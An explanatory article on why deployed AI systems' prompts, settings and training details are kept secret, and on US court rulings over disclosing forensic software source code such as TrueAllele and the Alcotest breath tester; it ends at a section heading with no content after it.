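# Secrecy and disclosure of system prompts, configurations and training details in deployed AI

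## What is kept secret about a deployed AI system, and on what grounds?

A deployed AI system is a model that an organisation has put to work on a real task, together with everything the organisation has set up around it. People who use the system, or whose affairs it helps to decide, normally see only its output. They seldom see the system prompt (the standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before the user's message) and almost never see the settings, filters and training data. The companies and public bodies that hold this material often want to keep it confidential, while people who dispute a result want to examine it. Courts have dealt with this conflict longest in criminal cases that depended on software for analysing breath and DNA samples. The conflict has since arisen over decisions about benefits and credit, and over large language models, the text-generating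 systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

Two organisations usually share control of a system. The provider develops or supplies the model, and the deployer uses it for a task; a company that runs its own chatbot is both. An affected person is someone about whom the system produces a decision, a score or a piece of evidence. An auditor is an outside examiner who has access to the system to assess it. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to find out the reasons for a result and to challenge it.

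### The parts of a deployed system

A deployed AI system is built on its model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The provider keeps them to itself unless it lets others download them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two such releases in August 2025. The weights stay fixed until the provider trains the model further or replaces it. They influence every answer, but nobody can look up a rule in them.

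A model's weights come from training data, mostly enormous collections of text, and from fine-tuning data, the examples used to adapt a trained model to a task or way of behaving. The provider usually holds both, but a deployer that fine-tunes a model on its own past cases holds those examples itself. Editing the data does not affect the model until someone trains it again.

Deployed systems also follow layers of instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, ranks these by authority. Root rules rank highest, and nothing in a conversation can override them. System-level rules, which OpenAI can vary by product or by the user's age, come next, followed by instructions from developers (customers who build on the model and are usually the deployers) and then those from users. Guidelines come last and are defaults that even context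 can override. OpenAI may insert system messages into a deployer's product without the deployer knowing what they contain or that they exist.

The deployer's system prompt sets the assistant's role, tone and task rules, and the deployer can rewrite it in minutes. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the model to follow a deployer's unexplained instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. One example is an airline that tells its assistant not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't mistake its remarks for a forecast of delays. The customer may never see that instruction. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) calls this arrangement a "prompt stack", in which an answer can reflect the wishes of several parties who cannot fully see one another's constraints.

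Prompts can change quickly. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) traces several edits to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok within one week of July 2025. Companies that publish their prompts tend to do so only in part. Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives one version of the core prompt for its current models, which the company uses in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic does not publish the versions for other chats.

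Everything else that someone sets around the model is called configuration. Retrieved documents are passages from a handbook, a database or the web that software adds to the model's input. Tools are programs the model can call, for instance to check a register or send an email. The deployer generally chooses the documents and tools, which supply the facts of a case, so an answer can change overnight when somebody updates a handbook. Anthropic wants its model to treat any instructions inside such material as information, not commands.

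Filters are programs, separate from the model, that block or flag its inputs or outputs. The provider and the deployer can each run their own and adjust them whenever a new kind of abuse appears. The published rules don't include much about these filters. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that the system people use also includes memory, monitoring and policy enforcement, and that the Spec does not cover every internal policy distinction.

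Sampling settings control how the model picks each next word from the probabilities it has computed. A looser setting makes the choice more random, so the same question can get different answers. The deployer sets these where the provider allows it. A related setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers, and the provider can make mistakes with it that users cannot diagnose. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened two of ChatGPT's thinking-time settings and unintentionally shortened a third, which it restored on 4 February.

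A threshold is the score that triggers an action. The deployer normally sets it, and moving it changes who gets refused even if every score stays the same.

The version identifies which weights, prompt and settings were in use at a given moment. Without it, inspectors may examine the wrong system. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. In June 2025, the company rolled back a version of another model less than a week after deploying it. Logs record the inputs, outputs and configuration. The provider and deployer may each keep some, and the logs grow with every use. They rarely affect a result at the time, but they may be the only way to reconstruct it later.

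### An invented example: the benefits office

The following case is invented. A benefits office uses an assistant, built on a commercial provider's model, to sort applications for housing support. Its system prompt includes four lines:

1. You sort housing-support applications for the office's caseworkers.
2. Count every deposit in the applicant's bank statements as income.
3. Score each application from 0 to 100 for likely eligibility, and give a one-sentence reason.
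4. Do not mention the score or these instructions in letters to applicants.

The scheme's published rules don't count a loan as income, but the second line makes the assistant count it, because borrowed money arrives as a deposit like any other. Suppose an applicant earns 1,250 a month and has borrowed 300 from a sister. The income limit, which the assistant retrieves from the office's handbook, is 1,400. The assistant adds the loan to the earnings, gets 1,550 and gives a score of 20. The office's threshold is 40, and a caseworker refuses applications below it after a quick look. The only reason in the applicant's letter is that household income exceeds the limit.

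The applicant can see the letter, the application, the bank statements and the published rules, but not the prompt, the score, the threshold, the model's version or the log. The applicant may not even know that software was involved. The letter alone does not show whether the cause was a wrong instruction, a misread bank statement, an out-of-date handbook or a caseworker's mistake, and each calls for a different argument on appeal. Seeing the second line would quickly settle which it was.

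The office can read that line but may not notice what is wrong with it. The provider has the weights but may never have looked at the office's prompt. *Information Flow* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes similar gaps: deployers lack information about the model, developers lack information about its use, and affected people may not know that an AI system is involved.

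The providers' rules on honesty also do little to help this applicant. OpenAI tells its models to keep prompt wording private by default and to refuse to confirm or deny confidential instructions. It also tells them not to apply instructions quietly in a way that misleads the user, unless the instructions are explicitly marked confidential. Anthropic wants users to learn what the model cannot help with, even if the model cannot say why. But the user here is the caseworker, and the applicant never takes part in the conversation.

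### What the law counts as a trade secret

Holders of such material often call it a trade secret. In the United States, the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) sets the legal test for claims under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. All forms of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, including programs and codes, can qualify if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The 2016 Act added the reference to people who could profit from the information, replacing an earlier reference to "the public". Reverse engineering, which is working out how a product functions by examining it, does not count as improper means.

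The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets three requirements for a trade secret. People in the relevant circles must not generally know the information or have ready access to it, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The "precise configuration and assembly" of components can be secret even if each component is well known, but a recital in the directive's explanatory preamble excludes trivial information. Whether a system prompt is secret in this sense, and whether it is more than trivial, are separate questions.

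Neither definition depends on how badly someone else needs the information. Any weighing of that need has to come from other rules, which the directive allows. It does not affect laws that require disclosure to the public or to authorities for reasons of public interest, and it shields people who reveal wrongdoing in order to protect the general public interest. Kilic (2024) argues in *Into Uncharted Waters* that these provisions are too narrow in practice. She says trade secrecy over source code, algorithms and training materials has become easier for holders to assert and harder for opponents to dispute, so she wants explicit public-interest exceptions like those for other intellectual property rights.

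In litigation, a claim of secrecy can lead to several outcomes short of publication. Privilege gives the strongest protection because it entitles the holder to withhold even relevant material, such as a client's confidential communications with a lawyer. Some American states recognise a privilege for trade secrets, but it is qualified and does not apply where secrecy would cause injustice.

A protective order lets named people inspect confidential material but forbids them to use it elsewhere or pass it on. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Confidential Discovery*, a guide to such orders in the American federal courts, a judge may grant one for "good cause", and the side that wants confidentiality has to justify it. With in camera review, the judge or authority inspects the material without the opposing party or the public. This protects the secret well, but the judge can easily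 miss problems that the opposing party would recognize. For example, a judge might find nothing odd in the second line of the office's prompt, whereas the applicant's lawyer, who knows about the sister's loan, would notice the problem immediately.

### Five grounds for secrecy

Competition is the most familiar reason for withholding details of an AI system, and trade-secret law mainly protects against competitors. This reason is strongest for weights and training data, since a rival who obtained the weights could run the model without paying to train it. It gives the benefits office little reason for secrecy because the office has no rivals, though the firm that supplied the assistant may have some.

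Security is a separate ground for secrecy. Neumann and colleagues accept that hiding prompts can serve legitimate purposes, such as stopping users from getting around safety mechanisms and preventing prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in the model's input to divert it from its instructions. OpenAI adds that a policy against revealing dangerous information can itself contain some of that information. These are good reasons to withhold the exact wording of a filter, but they don't apply to a rule about bank deposits.

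Officials who run fraud checks worry more about gaming, where people who know the test arrange to pass it without changing what it was supposed to measure. In a comment to NTIA, the law firm DLA Piper similarly warned that transparency makes a model easier for bad actors to manipulate. This is a good reason to hide a threshold that triggers an investigation, but a very weak one to hide a criterion that decides a legal entitlement. The public is supposed to know the conditions of an entitlement anyway, and an applicant who objects to one of them, such as the counting of loans, is not gaming the test.

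Privacy is a reason to withhold logs of other people's applications and fine-tuning data taken from old case files, because both contain details about third parties that no stranger should read. Removing names can address part of this concern. Privacy does not justify withholding an applicant's own record from that applicant.

Contract is another ground for secrecy. A provider's terms may forbid the deployer to show anyone the provider's material, and under the European Union's directive it is unlawful to disclose a trade secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement, unless the law requires or allows the disclosure. On its own, contract is the weakest of the five grounds, because the parties created the duty themselves and a public office could have asked for other terms before it signed.

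### Who is asking, and for what

The strength of these grounds depends on who would see the material. A person affected by a decision wants to challenge that one result. NTIA quotes a principle of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, that such a person should get plain information on the factors and logic behind the decision. For the refused applicant, that means the income figure, the rule that produced it and the log of the case. Most of the arguments about competition and security concern things the applicant does not need, such as the model's weights.

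An auditor assesses the whole system, so that one file is not enough. To find out how many people the second line has harmed, an auditor would have to run many applications with and without a loan, using the version in force at the time, and compare the scores. This requires much deeper access, including to other people's data, but that access can be given to a few named examiners under a duty of confidence.

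The public's interest is democratic oversight, which covers whether the office should use such an assistant at all and which rules it should apply. Nobody needs the applicant's file for this, but voters do need to see the rule on deposits, because they might want it changed even if the assistant applied it without error. Users of AI systems seem to want this kind of openness. In a survey of 109 people by Neumann and colleagues, respondents overwhelmingly wanted transparency about system prompts.

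## When have criminal courts ordered forensic source code disclosed?

Criminal courts in the United States have rarely ordered a company to disclose the source code of forensic software. Much of the case law is about TrueAllele, a program for analysing mixed DNA samples that the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics licenses to crime laboratories. Cybergenetics' own list of state cases, *TrueAllele Source Code*, has 24 entries from 2012 to 2026. Judges ordered the company to produce the code in three of them, and an appeal court reversed one of those orders.

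Mark Perlin, who designed the program and co-founded the company, was the prosecution's expert in the leading cases, so the judges heard much the same evidence. They disagreed mainly about what a defendant must show to see the code and whether tests of the program make reading it unnecessary.

### What TrueAllele calculates

A crime laboratory measures a DNA sample at a fixed set of positions, where people differ in how many times a short sequence repeats. Each person usually has two variants at each position, one from each parent. An analyst can directly compare a stain from one person with a suspect's profile. DNA from a gun that several people have handled is much harder to analyse, because their variants overlap, some fail to show up when there is too little DNA, and the laboratory's copying process adds false ones. Probabilistic genotyping software uses a statistical model to estimate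 which profiles could have produced such a mixture and how probable each is. TrueAllele, one such program, does this before comparing the results with the suspect's profile.

The program reports a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same data if an unrelated person contributed instead

A likelihood ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed to a DNA mixture, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. In the federal appeal ruling *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Bove (2026) describes a ratio of 11.5 trillion for DNA on a gun, meaning the mixture was that many times more likely if Anderson had contributed to it than if another Caucasian had.

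This ratio is not the probability that Anderson touched the gun. To get the odds that the DNA is his, a juror would have to multiply the ratio by the odds based on the other evidence. If those odds are one to a million, a ratio of 1,000 raises them only to one to a thousand. A ratio of 11.5 trillion overwhelms almost any starting odds, so a jury that believes the number has little left to decide about whose DNA it is, though the ratio doesn't show how the DNA got there.

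### Foley, Chubbs and Wakefield

Pennsylvania's Superior Court ruled against disclosure in *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), an early and influential decision. Perlin had put the probability of a chance match with the defendant at 1 in 189 billion, while other experts gave figures of 1 in 13,000 and 1 in 23 million. The court upheld the trial judge's decision to admit Perlin's testimony. It reasoned that scientists can validate a computerised process without the source code, that Cybergenetics could not market a program that was available for free, and that peer-reviewed studies had already tested the program. The commercial reason applies only if disclosure means publication, and an expert who reads the code under a protective order is not allowed to pass it on.

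The California Court of Appeal relied on *Foley* three years later, in *People v. Chubbs* (2015). Martell Chubbs was charged with the 1977 murder of a 17-year-old in Long Beach. One laboratory had matched him to the main male DNA profile and estimated that about 1 in 10,000 African Americans would share it. TrueAllele gave a ratio of 1.62 quintillion for the same evidence, more than 100 trillion times stronger. Chubbs's lawyer wanted the code to question Perlin about that gap. The trial judge agreed, and Perlin brought an encrypted copy to court, but the prosecution refused to hand it over. The judge then excluded the TrueAllele results.

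The appeal court reversed that decision, using a test from civil litigation. The owner must first show that the material is a trade secret, which nobody disputed here. The defendant must then make a "particularized showing" that the code is relevant and necessary to the defence, and that it is reasonable to think a fair outcome depends on it. If the defendant does so, the owner must explain why a protective order would not be enough. The court rejected the argument by Chubbs's lawyer that California's statutes on criminal cases let a judge restrict access to a trade secret but not refuse it.

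Chubbs failed at the second step. Allan Jamieson, a DNA expert for the defence, had declared that access to the code was the only satisfactory way to assess the analysis, but the court found that he had never explained how he would use it. The court also counted the defence lawyer's grasp of the method against the request, because it suggested that she could understand TrueAllele from the manuals, patents and articles she already had. That reasoning is hard to accept, because someone can understand a method and still not know whether a program carries it out correctly.

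The trial judge had also relied on the constitutional right to confront witnesses. The appeal court said that this right applies at trial and does not entitle a defendant to privileged material before then. The opinion is unpublished, and California's rules generally forbid lawyers to cite such opinions as authority, although judges in other states have considered it.

New York's highest court also upheld the use of TrueAllele without disclosure of its code, in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). A lower appeal court in that case had treated the program's results as statements by Perlin, its programmer, so the defence could exercise the right of confrontation by questioning him. However, he could only answer questions about faults he knew of.

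### United States v. Anderson

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled in *Anderson* on 26 March 2026. Police had found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's identification and two loaded magazines, in a bedroom where he was present. The state laboratory found several people's DNA on the gun but could not determine whether any of it was his. Police then turned to Cybergenetics. After the trial judge agreed to admit the ratio of 11.5 trillion, Anderson pleaded guilty to unlawful possession but kept the right to appeal on the DNA evidence.

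The appeal depended on *Daubert*, the 1993 Supreme Court decision that set the federal test for expert evidence. The side offering the evidence must persuade the judge that the expert's method is more likely than not to be reliable. Judges consider whether others can test the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it produces errors, what standards govern it and whether experts in the field accept it. The expert does not have to be right. If the judge admits the evidence, the other side can still challenge it before the jury.

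Bove considered the source code when assessing testability, and found that the defence had enough material to try to prove the program wrong. The defence had the mathematical algorithm that the code implements, access to a computer running TrueAllele, the profiles from the gun and from Anderson, and about 27,000 other profiles from a university laboratory. Prosecutors had handed over test records for the program's main components and a log of changes to the code, including bug fixes. Cybergenetics had also run the same evidence through five programs made by other developers, and all five gave similar ratios.

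The government cited 42 validation studies. Eight were peer-reviewed, and Perlin had co-written seven of those. Bove considered Perlin's authorship a subject for cross-examination and gave more weight to the papers' review by anonymous, independent scientists. On error rates, the government relied on a 2014 study by Perlin and Virginia's forensic science department, which found a false-positive rate of 0.005 per cent. Perlin estimated the rate for a ratio as high as Anderson's at about one in 146 trillion. Errors that rare cannot have been counted, so the estimate must be extrapolated, and its accuracy depends on the model and code behind it.

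A defence expert testified that software averages six errors per thousand lines of code. At that rate, TrueAllele's roughly 170,000 lines would contain about a thousand errors. The average does not show whether any of them would change a likelihood ratio. Bove called the argument speculation because nobody had linked it to Anderson's result.

The ruling's most general point is that "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device". Discovery is how each side obtains material from the other before trial. Bove took the fairness complaint seriously but held that other rules deal with it. Prosecutors must disclose certain material about their experts, and the Constitution requires them to hand over evidence that favours the defence. A judge can also exclude an expert who stonewalls under cross-examination. A defendant without the code may have a complaint about discovery, but the evidence can still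 be reliable enough to admit.

This division of labour works less well when a private company has the code. The rules that Bove listed mostly cover what the prosecution team possesses. In *Chubbs*, prosecutors argued that Cybergenetics was an investigating agency but later dropped the argument. If the company is outside the prosecution team, the defence has to subpoena it and persuade a judge to enforce the subpoena. *Anderson* did not decide when a judge should enforce one.

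Other courts have continued to admit the program's results. The record in *Anderson* included 37 such decisions, and a June 2026 press release from Cybergenetics is titled *TrueAllele Reliability Upheld in Over 50 Admissibility Challenges*.

### State v. Pickett and its four factors

The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, took the opposite view of the same program in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). In April 2017 two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police found a ski mask and a revolver along the escape route. Ordinary DNA analysis linked Corey Pickett to the mask, and TrueAllele linked him to both items. No New Jersey court had yet accepted the program, so the trial judge held a hearing under the older *Frye* test, which asks whether a method is generally accepted in its field.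 Perlin testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code and the records of its development, and the trial judge eventually refused.

The appeal judges reversed the refusal. They held that a defendant confronted with novel software of this kind is entitled to see its code under a protective order, as long as the defence shows a particularized need for it. To decide whether it has done so, a trial judge should consider:

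1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering production, including how far expert testimony supports the request;
2. how specific the request is;
3. how the court can safeguard the company's intellectual property, for example with a protective order;
4. any other relevant factors unique to the case.

Pickett's expert, systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, had filed a 24-page declaration explaining how engineers verify software, which documents he needed, and why he had to run the code as well as read it. The request named the version used in Pickett's case. Both sides had accepted in principle that a protective order could protect the company. On the last factor, the judges noted that a breath test can be checked against a blood sample, but there is no true value to compare a likelihood ratio with.

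*Chubbs* also required a particularized showing, but the California court demanded proof that the code was necessary, a much stricter test than New Jersey's requirement of a rational basis for looking at it. The two states' statutes on the privilege are nearly identical, including the exception for injustice, so the privilege itself does not account for the difference. Some of the difference comes from the evidence, because Adams explained in detail what Jamieson had only asserted.

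The Appellate Division also had to explain why it was departing from 18 earlier refusals, which it called a "house of cards" built on *Foley*. When the Pennsylvania court decided *Foley*, only two validation studies of TrueAllele had been published. Perlin was an author of both, which the court did not mention. Later judges cited *Foley* and then one another, and none examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. By 2021 there were 36 studies, seven of them in peer-reviewed journals, but Perlin had written six of the seven and advised on the other.

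New Jersey's attorney general objected to this account in Schwartz's *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae*, arguing that the other courts had held hearings with witnesses and exercised their own judgement. Cybergenetics' list partly supports this, since expert witnesses testified in 15 of its 24 cases. But a hearing can do little to answer the *Pickett* judges' question if the developer is the main witness and nobody on the other side has seen the code.

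Their other main reason was that errors had been found in other forensic programs, including the software in New Jersey's breath-testing device. They concluded from this that someone independent should check TrueAllele, not that it had similar faults.

### What followed Pickett

No public source seems to establish whether a defence expert ever read the code in Pickett's case. The trial court issued a protective order on 1 March 2021, and the next day the appeal judges refused to reconsider their ruling. On 4 March the state's Supreme Court halted the process so that prosecutors could ask for leave to appeal. Cybergenetics' list has no entry for the case after the prosecution's motion of 22 March 2021, though it covers other cases until February 2026. In that month's entry, a Georgia judge refused access in *State v. Deeds*. The 2021 opinion has stayed in use, and a New Jersey trial judge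 quoted it in 2025.

*Pickett* influenced a federal court within weeks. In *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania had set aside part of a subpoena to Cybergenetics but postponed its decision on the code so that the company could propose conditions for access. The company replied that it was unwilling to disclose the code at all, though it attached a protective order it had complied with in the past. On 26 February, Judge Donetta Ambrose ordered it to produce the code under a protective order, finding *Pickett* persuasive and stressing that DNA was central to the case against Ellis. Defence experts reviewed the code, but Ellis pleaded guilty and no appeal court considered the order.

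New Jersey's appeal court applied similar reasoning to facial recognition in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). Police had used the technology to identify Francisco Arteaga as a possible match from surveillance footage of a robbery, and witnesses then picked him out of a set of photos. The court ordered prosecutors to disclose information about the search and the system's error rates. The match was only an investigative lead, and the jury would not have heard it as expert evidence, but the defence needed the information to argue that police had fixed on the wrong person and that this had influenced the witnesses. The ruling goes further than *Pickett* in one respect, because it covers software that affects a case before any expert testifies.

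A court may still admit the evidence after the defence gets access to the source code. Lemieux (2025), in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, admitted results from STRmix, a competing DNA program, after twelve days of testimony and argument. The judge remarked that the defence's computer scientists called a comprehensive review of the software essential, but none of them had completed one for the hearing. Lerer (2025), in *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, argued for the defence that its review of the source code had been limited, and that no defendant's review could replace independent verification of the whole program. If so, a court order to disclose code to one defendant is a poor substitute for a proper inspection before laboratories start using the software.

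### Can testing take the place of reading the code?

The argument for testing is that a court cares about a program's answers, which can be checked directly. Testers mix DNA from known people, run the mixture through the program and see whether it includes someone who was absent or leaves out someone who was present. This will catch serious errors whether they come from the theory, the code or the operator. Guidelines from a scientific working group associated with the FBI require such tests but not source code review. Reading code is also slow, and Perlin estimated that one person, at ten lines an hour, would need about eight and a half years to get through TrueAllele's. Schwartz added that testing, not code review, had uncovered the errors in rival programs, though this is disputed.

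Critics answer that software engineering can introduce fatal flaws even when the science is sound. Upturn (2020), a group that works on justice in the use of technology, made this argument in its *Pickett* brief and pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used on Pickett's samples was newer than every validation study in the case. Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, two computer scientists who also filed a brief, argued that success on test samples does not guarantee success on different ones. A program may take one path through its code for most inputs and another, faulty path for a rare combination that nobody tested.

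Testing is also better at showing whether the program correctly includes or excludes a person than whether its ratio is the right size. Suppose a sound model would give a true contributor a ratio of a thousand, and a faulty program gives a billion. Both results correctly include the person, so a count of false positives and false negatives would record neither as an error.

The size of the ratios can be partly checked. If the model is correct, the ratios for people who did not contribute to a mixture should average no more than one, so at most one in a thousand of these people can get a ratio of 1,000 or more, and at most one in a million can get a ratio of a million or more. A defence expert with 27,000 profiles could compare each with a mixture and see whether high ratios turn up too often. This would usefully test ratios in the thousands, but directly testing a ratio of 11.5 trillion would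 take trillions of comparisons.

This leaves the *Anderson* ruling fairly strong on the question it decided. The defence there could run the program on data of its choice, and five other programs had produced similar ratios for the gun. An ordinary coding mistake in TrueAllele would be unlikely to appear in all of them, although they could share a doubtful statistical assumption. The argument is much weaker for *Chubbs*. Cybergenetics refused to give that defendant a working copy, which cost $60,000 to license, and offered only to run a limited set of defence data itself. A court that accepts testing in place of source code review should make sure that the defence can run its own tests.

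The two sides also disagree about which experts must accept TrueAllele. The Appellate Division required general acceptance in computer science as well as other fields. Bove confined the relevant field to forensic DNA identification and warned that including computer science would set no clear limit, because so many sciences use software. That is a reasonable concern about a rule of evidence, but it does not make DNA analysts good judges of whether 170,000 lines of code do what their author intended.

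### Showing a need for code that nobody has seen

Requiring defendants to show why they need source code can become circular. In *Chubbs*, the court asked what the code could reveal that would help the defence, which the defendant could hardly answer without seeing it. In *Anderson*, the defence similarly could not connect an average rate of coding errors to any particular fault in TrueAllele. The developer could have found such a fault but had no interest in looking for it on the defendant's behalf.

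Courts still have a reason to require some justification before ordering disclosure. Otherwise, a lawyer could demand the code of every device in a case simply to delay the case or to pressure the prosecution into dropping useful evidence. New Jersey's attorney general reported that within a month of *Pickett*, defence lawyers had cited it in two requests concerning software unrelated to DNA.

Adams's declaration shows how the defence can justify a request for source code it has not seen. An expert can explain what kinds of error occur in such software, which documents would reveal them and what tests the code would make possible. The defence can use a change log to narrow the request to the parts that programmers altered between the last validation study and the defendant's test. An unexplained discrepancy, like the one between Chubbs's two DNA figures, is also a specific reason to inspect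 the code. It seems fair to ask the defence for an inspection plan, but not for findings it could make only by inspecting the code.

Later experience also gives the sceptics some support. One of the experts who read the code in *Ellis* later testified for Anderson and, according to Bove, identified no problem from that review that connected the general error rate to TrueAllele. Bove took this as a further reason to refuse access. The evidence is weakened by the fact that the expert had wanted to see more of the code than he was shown and was still bound by the protective order in *Ellis*. Anderson's lawyers could have asked for permission to use what he had learned, but did not.

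### The dispute over a trade-secret privilege

Rebecca Wexler, an American law professor, argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that criminal courts should not recognise a trade-secret privilege. Trade-secret law is aimed at competitors, not defendants preparing for trial. In civil cases, courts commonly order companies to show each other valuable secrets under a protective order, and Wexler objects to giving a person facing prison less access than a company suing over money. She also sees the privilege as unnecessary, because judges can already refuse irrelevant or oppressive requests and limit the use of anything they order disclosed.

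The argument for the privilege is that it protects innovation. Perlin told the California court that Cybergenetics had spent millions of dollars over 20 years on TrueAllele, and that a competitor who obtained the code could easily copy it. In New Jersey he counted at least ten other groups with similar software. If every prosecution exposed the code to another set of lawyers and experts, developers might invest less in forensic tools, which also help clear innocent people. Punishing someone for leaking the code would not make it secret again.

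These are good reasons to set strict conditions on disclosure, but much weaker reasons to refuse it completely. As Schwartz noted, the makers of STRmix let defence experts inspect its code under a confidentiality agreement, and STRmix remains one of TrueAllele's main competitors. This suggests that a company can show its code to defendants and stay in business. Cybergenetics also holds a patent on TrueAllele, which gives it some protection without secrecy, though the patent documents do not contain the code.

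Wexler has the better argument on balance, but abolishing the trade secret privilege would change less than one might expect. The decision in *Chubbs* depended on the privilege, but the judges in *Anderson* found the evidence reliable without the code, so they did not need to decide whether a trade secret could be withheld. The court in *Pickett* ordered disclosure with the privilege in place, holding that it must give way when a fair trial requires the information. The proof of need that a court demands probably matters more than whether a privilege exists.

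### Terms of access

By the end of the argument in *Pickett*, the prosecution accepted that the defence could see the code, but the two sides still disagreed about the conditions. Under the confidentiality agreement Cybergenetics first offered, an expert would read the code on camera and under supervision, at a time and place the company chose, and then hand over any notes. The prosecution later dropped several conditions, including large inspection fees and the surrender of notes, and offered to hold the inspection at the prosecutor's office. Its terms were still far from what the defence proposed.

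| Issue | Prosecution's later terms | Defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Supervised inspection on a computer that the prosecution provides | Inspection on a stand-alone computer that Cybergenetics provides |
| Notes and copies | Handwritten notes only; no photographs or copying | Notes, necessary software, and excerpts or screenshots for the expert's report |
| Breach | Automatic liability of $1 million, even for negligence | Civil and criminal sanctions for wilful violations |
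| Insurance and forum | $3 million of liability cover; lawsuits in Pennsylvania | No such condition |

The defence also agreed to exclude anyone with a commercial or employment interest in competing software, to file the material under seal and to use it only in Pickett's case.

Adams objected that the company's conditions would prevent a proper review because he could not compile or run the code, and a ban on email would make it hard to consult experts in biology and statistics. The Appellate Division agreed that it made little sense to review the program by eye and take notes by hand when its own developer estimated that reading it would take more than eight years. The court found no precedent for the $1 million penalty. It cited a model protective order from the federal court in northern California, which hears some of the most valuable patent cases in the world. That order imposes no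 automatic financial liability and lets experts print portions of the code. The appellate judges left the final terms to the trial judge.

The penalty would deter experts even if nobody ever broke the agreement. A public defender's expert may earn a few thousand dollars from a case, and few would risk $1 million over an honest mistake. Terms like these can amount to a refusal while letting a company tell the court that it has offered access. The New Jersey trial judge who denied Pickett's request had cited the state's willingness to let an expert view the code and take notes.

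## What did inspection of forensic code find?

Inspections of forensic code have found real faults, but few have been shown to have changed a verdict. The faults include wrong methods that were coded correctly, coding mistakes in sound methods, and undocumented changes that make a program do something its published description leaves out. Black-box testing, which judges a program only by its outputs, catches some of these faults much more easily than others.

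### The Alcotest breath-testing machine

In New Jersey, driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent is an offence in itself, so a breath test can be enough to convict. Twenty drivers challenged the state's breath-testing machine, the Alcotest 7110, in *State v. Chun*. The machine measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell that reacts to alcohol, so two breaths give four readings. It reports the lowest, dropping the third decimal.

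The manufacturer, Draeger, at first refused to show its source code. The retired judge who heard the evidence for the New Jersey Supreme Court had to rely on tests with samples of known alcohol concentration, and he found the machine reliable. Draeger then joined the case, and the court ordered an inspection. The order, *State v. Chun* (2007), made the defendants pay for an independent software company acceptable to Draeger, or chosen by the retired judge if the two sides could not agree. The company had to follow an agreed method and report within 90 days. The defence used Base One Technologies, according to a lawyer's post copied into an online forum thread, *Minnesota Defendant wins breathalyzer source code*. Draeger had its own expert, Bruce Geller.

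The final ruling, the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), describes one clear coding error, which Geller found. When the readings from two breaths differ too much, the machine takes a third breath, for a total of six readings. The programmer had set aside memory for only four. The program therefore lost the second fuel-cell reading, and if that was the lowest, the machine reported the next lowest instead, which could only hurt the driver. The printout still listed all six readings correctly, so the court ordered prosecutors to recalculate every pending result that involved a third breath.

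The defence's expert reported thousands of other programming errors, but the judges regarded them as matters of style or theory. They also ordered the state to have a disabled software feature restored, so that the machine would shut down after a catastrophic error. They found no evidence that the feature's absence could have produced a false reading.

Both sets of reviewers missed that the program adjusts for the fuel cell reading too low as it ages. If a control test detects ageing, the program raises the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading. This came out only when the retired judge summoned Draeger's programmer, Brian Shaffer, who revealed it near the end of his testimony.

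This adjustment is small but can change the reported result near the legal limit. Suppose the infrared reading is 0.084 and the fuel-cell reading is 0.079. Adding a quarter of the gap, 0.00125, lifts the lower reading to just over 0.080, and the reported result goes from 0.07 to 0.08. The court accepted the adjustment as scientifically sound because it compensates for only part of what an ageing cell misses, but ordered the state to recalibrate the machines every six months instead of every year. The judges also acknowledged that the adjustment undercut Draeger's marketing, which had presented the two measurements as independent.

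The fault with the widest effect came out in testimony before anyone inspected the source code. It concerned the machine's tolerance, which is how far the readings may differ before the machine requires a third breath. A trial judge in an earlier case had mistakenly described the permitted tolerance as twice what it was. The official who had set the original figure knew the judge's arithmetic was wrong, but the state had Draeger reprogram the machine to use the wider range.

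The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected the doubled tolerance and gave an example of a result that prosecutors could no longer use to prove the offence. The driver's four readings were 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084, which average 0.086. The proper limits were 0.081 and 0.091, so the 0.080 reading was out of range. Under the doubled tolerance, the limits were 0.076 and 0.096, so the machine would have accepted all four readings without requiring another breath. Prosecutors had to check every pending two-breath result this way.

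The court otherwise upheld the Alcotest, and did so again in 2013. Lawyers for 20 people charged with drunk driving had argued that the state never made the software revisions ordered in 2008, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013).

Minnesota had a similar dispute over another breath-testing machine, the Intoxilyzer 5000EN. After experts reviewed its code, the state's Supreme Court in 2012 upheld the use of most of the machine's results. The main exception was some reports that a driver had not blown enough air, which the courts would not accept without other evidence.

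### New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool

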